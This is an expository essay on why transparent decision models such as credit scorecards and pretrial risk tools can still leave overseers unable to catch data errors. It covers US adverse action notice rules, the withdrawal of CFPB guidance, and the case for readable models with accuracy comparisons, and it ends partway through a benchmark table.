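# When a transparent AI model fails to inform the person overseeing it

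## How a model can be open to inspection and still leave its overseer uninformed

Banks, courts and employers use statistical models to help make many decisions about people, and somebody has to check the results. An overseer is anyone with that job: the person the decision is about, the employee who reviews the case, an outside auditor or regulator, or the developer who built the model. A model is transparent when its inputs, weights and rules are open to inspection, whether or not a given reader learns anything from them. Transparency often doesn't make the overseer's job easy, and a very simple model is enough to see why.

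A scorecard is one of the simplest kinds of model. The lender gives an applicant points for each of several factors, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. An invented example has four factors: payment record, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), length of credit history, and recent inquiries (checks by other lenders the applicant has applied to). The pass mark is 60, and the lender refuses an applicant who scores 48.

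But one entry in her file is wrong. She owes $2,700 on a card with a $9,000 limit, so her utilisation is 30%. Somebody typed the limit as $3,000, so the file shows 90%. With the correct limit, she would have earned 22 points for utilisation instead of 8, and the lender would have approved her.

| Factor | Maximum | Points on the recorded data | Points on the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 22 | 22 |
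| Credit utilisation | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Length of history | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 62 |

Now suppose the lender publishes the whole scorecard, with the points for every band of every factor. This doesn't reveal the error, which is in the data rather than the model. Anyone who adds up the points gets 48, which is the right score for a person at 90%. Some applicants really are at 90%, so an 8 given by mistake looks the same as a correct one. Even a refusal notice that gave high utilisation as the main reason would accurately describe what the scorecard did with her file.

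Once she has seen the 90% and recognised it as a mistake, she can use the published points table to work out that the mistake lost her 14 points and the loan, but the table can't help her find the mistake.

Something close to this happened in San Francisco in July 2017. Courts there used the Public Safety Assessment, a points tool that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will return to court and stay out of trouble. The model is easy to inspect because APPR's *How the PSA Works*, its official guide, lists all nine factors and the points each one carries. A judge followed the tool's recommendation and released a man arrested for gun possession. Five days later a photographer was shot dead, and prosecutors charged the released man and one other person. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the non-profit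 that ran the assessments told reporters that her staff had apparently miscounted the days he had already spent in jail. ABC7 News described the error as a "no" to the ninth question, about an earlier sentence served, where the answer should have been "yes". The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the score, and the judge, at least in theory, also had the man's criminal record, which could have revealed the error. Such errors may not have been rare. A spokesman for the district attorney told the US public radio network NPR, whose story KPBS carried, that the calculations had gone wrong "on many occasions".

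This is not an argument for secrecy, which can cause the opposite problem. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion piece in The New York Times, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. The parole board had turned him down after a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk model whose maker keeps the weights secret. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, but without the weights he couldn't show how it had affected his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. He eventually won parole by arguing for release despite the score. Unlike the invented applicant, he knew that an input was wrong, but he lacked the weights that a published scorecard would give her.

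Checking one's own file is not always enough either. For three weeks in the spring of 2022, a coding fault at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, altered some of the scores it sent to lenders. *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (National Mortgage Professional, 2022) reported that the fault may have miscalculated certain "attributes", the figures that go into the scoring models. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people had their scores move by 25 points or more, and that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. The credit reports were unaffected, so a borrower who read hers would have found no sign of the error, which arose when the score was calculated from the report.

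### What people do with an explanation

Broadly, an explanation is any information someone gives an overseer about a model or a decision. The overseer may want to do four different things with it, and succeeding at one doesn't guarantee succeeding at another.

The overseer may want to predict the model's output, which researchers call simulation. Anyone who can add can do this perfectly with a published scorecard, but correctly predicting the output of 48 in the invented case helps nobody.

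She may want to notice that a particular output is wrong. This error detection requires comparing the output, or an input behind it, with something outside the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured this ability separately from the ability to predict the model's output. They asked people to guess what price a model would predict for an apartment and then, after showing them the prediction, to estimate the price themselves. Their experiments suggest a real danger that a person who guesses well will still go along with a bad prediction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides noticing an error into having the right information, detecting the relevant cue in it, and interpreting that cue correctly. In San Francisco, the information was available but nobody detected the cue.

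She may want to prove that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what such a proof takes when the fault is in the data. Write *x* for the applicant's true data, *x̃* for the data on file, and *d̂* for the decision the model gives on whatever data it receives. Assume that the model itself is sound. If she can prove that her true data are *x*, and if

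*d̂*(*x*) ≠ *d̂*(*x̃*),

then the lender should reverse the decision by its own standards. Here *d̂*(*x̃*) is a refusal, at 48 points, and *d̂*(*x*) is an approval, at 62. She needs both halves. Had the true figure earned her 15 points, for a total of 55, the entry would have been just as wrong and the refusal would have stood. The assumption that the model is sound looks strong, but the lender is badly placed to dispute it, since it would have to cast doubt on the model it relies on.

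Contestation means proving a decision wrong so that somebody reverses it. It is easy to confuse with recourse, where a person accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a different one next time. Recourse advice for this applicant would be to lower her utilisation to 30%, but it is already at that level.

Finally, she may want the decision corrected, which requires someone with the power to change it and a reason to do so. This can be slow even when the law is on her side. An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet and so could not get a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, saying the agency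 had already told her enough. The dispute went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first judgment. The proceedings concerned her right to an explanation, and the court was not asked to decide whether she was creditworthy.

### Who is checking

Other people besides the applicant might have caught the mistyped limit. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report by Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas for CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, sorts the people who receive explanations into four groups: those affected by decisions, human operators, regulators together with judges and auditors, and data science teams. These groups correspond to the four overseers, and each has a different question.

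The affected person wants to know whether the decision about her is right and, if not, how she can show it. She knows her own card limit better than anyone, but she may see very little of the file. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates two questions she might ask. The first is why the model gave this result and not the one she expected, which fits the applicant with a false entry. The second is what would have to change for her to get a different result, which leads towards recourse.

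The case reviewer must decide whether to let a particular output stand. A loan officer who sees 90% and 8 points in the file has no reason to question them, because they agree perfectly, unless the card statement is also at hand. CERRE reports that the European Court of Justice, in two rulings on algorithms that look for terrorism risks, held that staff who receive an alert must be able to understand the reasons for it, so that they can spot false alarms and possible discrimination. Review is harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing only the agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors.

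An auditor or regulator checks whether the whole system works as its owner claims and complies with the law. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that these outsiders may want rigorous documentation to show compliance. They may review a hundred thousand decisions together, so they are unlikely to notice one mistyped limit. But if the lender's staff regularly mistype limits, an auditor who checks a sample of files against card statements could discover the pattern, which no single applicant could do.

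The developer asks why the model behaves as it does and what to change. In the invented case, nothing needs to change, because the scorecard works and a search for bugs would find none.

An explanation that helps one overseer may be useless to another. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) uses the example of an X-ray diagnosis. A radiologist wants to know which visual features mattered, other physicians want the interpretation, and a developer wants the weights and the flow of activations through the network. Giving a physician the developer's explanation would be transparent, but it wouldn't provide the interpretation the physician needs.

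### What there is to know about a model

People who call for transparency often don't say what they want to see. The lender's points table and pass mark describe the model's rules and are the same for every applicant. CERRE calls explanations of a whole system "global" and explanations of a single output "local".

The applicant also needs to see the 90% that went into this decision. The Equifax fault suggests that she needs to see the figure as the model received it, because her credit report may be correct even when the model's input is wrong.

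An overseer may also need to know how the model's output changes when its inputs change. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people should learn what data the decision maker used about them and also get "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited set of inputs of their own choosing. If the model is a scorecard, the overseer can work out the effect of a change by hand from the points table. If its factors interact in thousands of ways, she would have to run the model to find out.

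The last kind of information concerns the internal mechanism, which is how the model gets from the inputs to the output. In a scorecard the mechanism is addition, so anyone who has the rules also has the mechanism. But a developer can publish all of a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, and CERRE observes that the raw values are meaningless to a reader even in very basic examples. A network can therefore be transparent in the strict sense even though most people learn nothing from inspecting it.

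In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. For a credit profile like CK's, it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. She may check whether the data are correct under a separate right, the right of access to the data themselves. So even if a lender explained its scorecard clearly to the invented applicant, she would still have to ask for her file to check the data in it.

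Even the file does not contain the fact that decides her case, which is that her limit is $9,000. That figure is in her agreement with the card company. Rules, recorded inputs, what-if results and mechanism are all facts about the model and what went into it. Somebody still has to check one of them against facts outside the model, and the information they get has to make that possible.

There are four main views of what that information should be. On the credit-law view, which has shaped American lending since the 1970s, a refused applicant needs a short, accurate list of the main factors that counted against her. On the readable-model view, institutions should use models simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. On the contestation view, the person affected needs grounds for showing that a decision was wrong, and a procedure that obliges somebody to answer her. On the mechanistic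 view, the overseer needs an account of the model's internal components and how they interact to produce its behavior.

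## The credit-law view: a few accurate reasons are enough

The credit-law view grew out of a legal duty US lenders have had for half a century. A lender that refuses an application, or worsens the terms of an existing account, must send an adverse action notice. The notice either states the principal reasons or tells the person she has a right to ask for them. Lenders usually give each reason as a reason code, a short standard phrase that names one factor that counted against her, such as "length of employment". They don't have to publish the model or explain how it works.

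### How the duty arose

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against borrowers, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Senate Banking Committee's report from that year, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes, says that having to explain refusals will discourage lenders from discriminating. It also says that applicants will learn something useful, such as that they had changed jobs too recently or already had too much debt. In another passage, which the financial technology newsletter Fintech Takes reproduces, the committee wrote that when a lender acts on wrong or inadequate information, a statement of reasons gives the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake". This last purpose is the one that matters to the invented applicant with the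 mistyped card limit.

According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis by a non-profit research centre, lenders complained that a complicated judgement could not be reduced to a few phrases. They also worried about revealing commercially sensitive information and about the work of explaining each refusal individually. In response, the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules (Regulation B), provided example methods in 1982 for picking the reasons out of a credit score, and in 1985 it drafted sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. It warned lenders not to reprint the form and tick whichever reason came closest. Fintech Takes reports that most of them did exactly that for the next 35 years, because the notices went to people they didn't want as customers and the standard form looked like the safest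 choice.

Credit scores brought a second list of reasons. FICO launched its widely used score in 1989, and lenders that relied on such a score could pass on the reason codes that came with it. Since July 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act has also required them to disclose the score itself (Federal Reserve Board, 2011), along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Lenders must still give their own reasons for a refusal, which may include things the score leaves out.

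Dodd-Frank also moved the power to write these rules from the Board to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the rules that December without adding substantive obligations, so the rules that now apply to machine learning are largely those written for scorecards and loan officers.

### What the lender has to tell her

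Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it tells her that she may ask for reasons instead of giving them, she has 60 days to ask under the sample form, and the lender has another 30 to answer.

The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just write that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling the invented applicant "you scored 48 and needed 60" would be accurate but would still break the rule.

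Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, the lender needn't describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that uses a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see its connection with credit, as with "age of automobile". Comment 9(b)(2)-5 lets lenders choose among methods for deciding which factors were the principal ones. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

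When people and models share the decision, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the loan officer reviewed. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must report the bankruptcy.

A lender using the invented scorecard could satisfy all this with two words, "credit utilisation". The applicant wouldn't learn that her file shows 90%, that this earned her 8 points out of 30, or even whether her utilisation was too high or too low. The lender would have to write in this reason itself, because it isn't among the 23 on the main sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The closest is probably "excessive obligations in relation to income", but the scorecard doesn't look at income, and the appendix doesn't let lenders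 tick the closest item when it isn't the actual reason. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

### The case for a short list

The best argument for this approach is that the lender and the applicant know different things. The lender knows which factors led to the rejection, and the applicant knows her own finances, so neither is likely to find the mistyped limit alone. When the lender gives "credit utilisation" as a reason, the applicant can check it against her balance and the limit in her card agreement.

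The full points table gives her no reason to look at one row before another. With four rows she could check them all, but FinRegLab describes lending models with hundreds or thousands of inputs. With that many, a short list spares her from checking entries that barely affected the result. She can also use it without understanding statistics or knowing what kind of model the lender used.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the sample forms tell her which agency supplied it, that she can get a free copy within 60 days, and that she may dispute anything inaccurate in it. A dispute may not get the error fixed. The report will show the false limit if the credit bureau made the mistake, but not if the lender's own clerk did. In that case, the rules on reasons don't require the lender to tell her which figure it used. But she could notice that a refusal for high utilisation doesn't fit a report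 that shows 30%, and ask the lender why. In the Equifax fault of 2022, when the reports were correct but the scores were not, a stated reason that didn't fit the report might have been a borrower's only clue to the error.

The duty to explain a refusal deters discrimination even if the applicant throws the letter away. A lender that must write down an accurate reason for each refusal has to know what the reason was and be prepared to defend it in court. In a 2004 case that the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites, a federal appeals court said that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

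FinRegLab notes that regulators and public interest groups can also use the notices to decide where to investigate further. Lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months, so an auditor could go through thousands of refusals and count how often each reason appears. If "credit utilisation" suddenly became twice as common at one branch, someone could check how the staff there enter card limits.

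All of this depends on listing the right factors, and even for a scorecard there is more than one defensible way to choose them.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The invented scorecard never subtracts points. Every applicant earns something on each factor, so a factor can count "against" her only by comparison with some higher number of points that she might have earned. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 gives two examples of where that number could come from. The lender can use the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants. Either way, it subtracts her points from the average on each factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. If *p*ⱼ is her points on factor *j* and *m*ⱼ is the comparison group's average, the shortfall is

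*s*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ

and the shortfalls on all the factors add up to the gap between the group's average total and hers.

Suppose the two groups of applicants have the averages shown here.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 22 | 24 | 2 | 36 | 14 |
| Credit utilisation | 8 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
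| Length of history | 12 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Recent inquiries | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 61 | 13 | 78 | 30 |

Her biggest shortfall is in utilisation when she is compared with people who only just passed, but in her payment record when she is compared with everybody. Her file and the scorecard are the same in both calculations.

The ranking changes because the comparison group changes, while her own points stay the same. The second group averages 12 points more than the first for payment record, but only 2 points more for utilisation. Her patchy payment record sets her apart from the average applicant, who earns 36 of the 40 points available for it, but not from people who barely pass the mark, since their records tend to be patchy too.

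Both methods describe the scorecard accurately, but the second can hide the error. If the lender uses it and gives only one reason, her notice will list "payment record". She will check that record, find it correct and probably conclude that the refusal was fair.

The lender arguably owes her a second reason, which would put utilisation back in the explanation. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, and a shortfall of 12 beside one of 14 looks principal by any ordinary standard. But FinRegLab points out that the law sets no metric or threshold for judging whether reasons are accurate and specific enough, so a lender that gave only one could argue that it had complied.

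Giving her more reasons is not always better. This scorecard has only four factors, so a list of four reasons would name them all and tell her no more than the blank scorecard would. It would include length of history, on which she scored the same as the people who just passed.

FinRegLab mentions a third common benchmark, the maximum number of points available. Here the shortfalls from that maximum are 18, 22, 8 and 4, so utilisation again comes first. The official interpretation allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either of its two example methods. This test is loose because the two examples can give different results for the same person.

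An error can also decide a case without ranking near the top under any of these methods. Another applicant might have 19 points for payment record, 14 for utilisation, 20 for length of history and 5 for recent inquiries, for a total of 58. Her file includes an inquiry that never happened, which lowered her score by 3 points. Without it she would have scored 61 and got the loan. Yet recent inquiries rank third against all three benchmarks, behind payment record and utilisation, so a lender that gave two reasons would not mention the false entry. The 3 points matter because she is so close to the pass mark, which the shortfalls don't take into account.

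For similar reasons, the list is a poor guide to getting approved next time. Suppose the first applicant's 90% had been correct, and she then raised her utilisation score to 18, the average for people who just passed. Her total would be 58, and she would still be refused. FinRegLab notes more generally that the factors that mattered most are often not the ones a person can change. A bankruptcy may weigh more than anything else in a file, but it stays on a credit report for seven to ten years whatever the person does.

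### When the model has a thousand inputs

Subtraction works for a scorecard because each factor has its own points. A machine-learning model trained to find patterns in past loans usually has no table of points, so lenders tend to use a separate tool to estimate how much each input contributed. These estimates are often Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. How closely the estimates match the model is disputed, and so is how to measure the match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

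Even with a perfect tool, the lender would have to reduce the result to about four phrases. A model with 1,500 inputs will have many near-duplicates, and FinRegLab compares the inputs to a large box of crayons. Three lenders analysing the same refusal by the same model might all find that crimson, cherry and ruby mattered most, but rank them in a slightly different order. A fourth could report all three as "red", which leaves room on the notice for blue and green. That notice would be more consistent and would arguably tell the applicant more about the model.

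But grouping makes mistakes harder to find. "Use of credit" might cover her card limits, her balances, how many cards she has and how all of these have changed over two years, and the error could be in any of them. FinRegLab accepts that the level of detail that best helps people find errors may not be the best for teaching them to manage their credit. It also warns that heavy compression gives lenders more opportunity to hide a factor they would rather not disclose.

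Some of what a complex model does is hard to express as a list of reasons. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments raise the predicted risk much more when the mortgage is large. A lender could report late payments and mortgage balance as two reasons, but the applicant might not realise that the combination mattered. The same input, such as high utilisation, may also raise the predicted risk for some borrowers and lower it for others, so an applicant who reads only "use of available credit over time" can't tell whether she should borrow more or less. This is less of a problem for someone who suspects an error than for someone who wants advice, because an applicant can check whether a figure is correct without knowing which way it pushed the result.

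A different problem arises when a lender uses data that people don't expect it to have. The CFPB addressed this in a September 2023 circular, published in the Federal Register as CFPB (2024). If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, the CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason to give, though the lender may see her profession as a matter of future earnings. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to go beyond "purchasing history" and give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued the card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had reduced credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

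Specific wording is particularly useful for finding errors in this kind of data. If a data broker has recorded the wrong profession for an applicant and the stated reason is "insufficient projected income", she will check her payslips, which are correct. She would have found the mistake if the reason had mentioned her profession.

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A lender that can't give specific and accurate reasons may not use the model. In a footnote, the CFPB added that tools which explain a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

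An earlier CFPB blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, presented the old rules as flexible enough for AI, since a lender needn't say how or why a factor counted and may give a reason whose relevance is unclear to the applicant. The CFPB later added a note at the top of the post calling it an incomplete description of the law. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same comments, arguing that naming the factor precisely may be even more important because the lender doesn't have to explain the connection. This seems right, since an applicant who is given "age of automobile" as a reason knows how old her car is, even if she doesn't understand why it matters.

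### The withdrawal of the circulars and the 2026 rule

Neither circular is in force today, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in a notice covering 67 guidance documents (CFPB, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*, the agency wanted to reduce the burden on companies, avoid overlap with other regulators and remove guidance that went further than the law. The agency said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers, observes that the CFPB didn't dispute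 the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice.

The CFPB's withdrawal of the circulars did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. Regulation B and its official commentary, which the CFPB did not withdraw, still require accurate reasons and forbid lenders to omit a principal reason or tick the nearest item. Applicants lost the regulator's published opinion on how those rules apply to shopping data and opaque models. The CFPB is now less likely to object if a lender writes "purchasing history", though a court could still find the phrase too vague.

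The next change to Regulation B was more extensive, but it did not change adverse action notices. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group without adequate business justification. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes that companies design for disadvantaged groups. The agency had received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule had an effective date of July 21, 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance sued to have it struck down. Even a hostile account, NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), lists adverse action notices among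 the provisions that remain untouched.

The rule may still weaken the notices as a deterrent. Fintech Takes describes a hypothetical lender that marks applicants down for having an old or cheap phone, which people over 40 are more likely to own. Under the earlier version of Regulation B, a notice revealing this could have led to a claim that the lender was disadvantaging older applicants, whatever its intentions. Under the 2026 version, someone would have to show that the lender chose phones as a stand-in for age and meant to treat people differently. The lender must still disclose the factor, but doing so carries less legal risk. Mortgages are a partial exception, because the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects, and some states have similar laws.

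### What lenders object to

The 1970s complaint that no one can reduce a complicated decision to a few reasons has returned with machine learning. Although Fintech Takes is sympathetic to lenders, it rejects the complaint, citing FinRegLab's finding that some tools identify the features that mattered for a rejected applicant, even in complex models. FinRegLab's own account is more guarded, because other tools did badly and the gaps tended to be widest on complex models. So the complaint is wrong as a general claim, but a particular lender may well be unable to give accurate reasons with the tool it uses.

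A simpler complaint is that precise notices take time and money to produce, and lenders see no return on explaining themselves to people they have just turned down. This is true, and it is also why the law requires them to explain. Fintech Takes suggests, though, that banks are missing an opportunity with their existing customers. A bank that refuses a loan to a customer it values usually sends her the same generic letter as everyone else, when a useful explanation might persuade her to stay.

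A subtler objection is that accurate reasons can crowd out useful ones. Suppose a lender turns down a teacher partly because it expects cuts to school budgets in her state. If the notice has room for only four reasons and one is "teacher", the lender may have to leave out something she could work on, such as her card balances, in favor of a job she won't change to get a loan. This would be a good argument if notices were only meant to give advice. But Congress also wanted them to expose mistakes and deter discrimination, so the lender has to report what really drove the decision. If she left teaching two years ago, for example, the notice would show her that the lender's information is out of date. Lenders can also add advice without removing any of the principal reasons.

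Disclosing reasons can also help applicants game the model. In another of Fintech Takes' examples, a lender finds that people who type their applications in capital letters repay less often. Once it gives this as a reason, applicants will switch to lower case without becoming more likely to repay. Late payments are different, because a person who responds by paying on time does become a better risk. The rules make no exception for factors that stop predicting repayment once people know about them. A lender that doesn't want to disclose such a factor can leave it out of the model, and honest applicants would seem to lose nothing.

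Fraud is the most serious of these worries, because a detailed list of reasons could show a criminal with an invented identity what to fix before trying again. The rules give lenders some protection by letting them withhold weights, thresholds and the way a factor counted. The checklist also includes phrases such as "unable to verify employment" and "unable to verify residence", from which an honest applicant can learn what to put right without learning how the lender became suspicious. But these phrases are lawful only if they are accurate, so a lender that refused somebody because of an odd pattern in how she filled in the form couldn't use them. It would have to describe the pattern, and the next fraudster would then know to avoid it.

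## The readable-model view: use models simple enough to follow

A lender that explains a complex model with a separate tool has to trust both the tool and the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks institutions should avoid this problem by using models people can follow directly. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the fullest case for this view.

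She mainly objects to explanations that imitate a "black box", a model that is secret or too complicated to understand. If the imitation matched the black box for everybody, it could replace the black box. So if people still need the black box, the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation and can't tell that it is false.

Rudin also argues that complicated models give people more chances to enter data incorrectly. COMPAS, the risk model in Glenn Rodríguez's case, uses more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the invented scorecard, which has four entries, the chance is about 4%. This is a good reason to prefer short models, but the calculation leaves out how much each mistake matters. One false entry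 among 130 may barely change a score, whereas the invented applicant lost 14 points and the loan because of one mistyped limit.

### How readable models work

Rudin offers no single definition of a readable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. For tables of data she generally favours short models, since a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from data on Broward County, Florida, by looking for the list with the lowest value of

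share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them without testing them. This search took under a minute. Rudin reports that the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from the same county.

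A point system works like the invented scorecard, but an algorithm can choose the factors and the points together. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from five yes-or-no items. They include one point for two or more prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or over. The risks it assigns to each total *s* fit the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − *s*)).

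A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and nothing else on the list scores 2, which gives a risk of 73%.

An additive model has a separate curve for each factor. To score an applicant, one reads off the height of each curve at her value and adds the heights to a starting figure, *b*:

log-odds of default = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

A fixed formula then turns the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) into a probability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes point systems as a special case of this family. In the invented scorecard, the curves are made of flat steps, and the mistyped limit moved the applicant from the 22-point step for utilisation to the 8-point step. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees, each using one factor.

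A purely additive model can't represent how one factor's effect depends on another. In FinRegLab's example, late payments matter more when the mortgage is large. To capture this, the developer would have to add a joint term for the two factors, which is harder to read than a curve for a single factor.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO gave researchers a credit dataset and asked for an explainable model of default risk. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, describes the goal as building a complicated black box and explaining it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead.

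*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes that entry. The team sorted 23 factors into ten groups, built a small additive model for each group, and combined the ten results into one probability of default. The curves changed in steps, and the team could force a curve to go only up or only down, so that a worse payment record could never improve anyone's score. The model's accuracy, averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test sets, matched that of the standard machine-learning methods they tried.

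The team attributed this success to the 23 factors already being meaningful, which left little for a complex model to add. This also limits the result, because it depended on someone turning raw credit records into sensible factors before the contest began.

The entry also produced short rules that summarised the model's behaviour. In one, the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data whose "external risk estimate" was 63 or less and whose credit utilisation was at least 73%. A rule like this could help the applicant with the mistyped limit more than a reason code alone would, because she knows her utilisation is 30% and could see that the rule shouldn't apply to her.

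FICO named contest winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. It scored explanations on how useful they were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to go through. The contest is therefore better evidence of what helps a developer than of what helps a refused applicant.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for data in tables with meaningful columns. In slides for the Philadelphia Fed, she wrote that most methods are equally accurate on such data. She has some support from older work, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

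Newer comparisons are less favourable to simple models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does, averaged 0.715. CatBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees that correct one another's errors, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, averaged 0.764 and beat logistic regression on every dataset. In every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank about five more correctly than logistic regression.

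They didn't test an additive model with curves, which is a stronger readable competitor. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets from many fields, includes one, the EBM. It rates methods with the Elo system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings from October 2026.

| Type of model | AUC on 14 credit datasets (Baesens and colleagues) | Elo on 51 mixed datasets (*TabAbax*) |
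|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.715 | 988 |
| Additive model with curves (EBM) | not tested | 1,254 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost; LightGBM) | 0.750 | 1,411 |
| Best pretrained model (TabPFN-3; Kumo-Tabular) | 0.764 | 1,957 |

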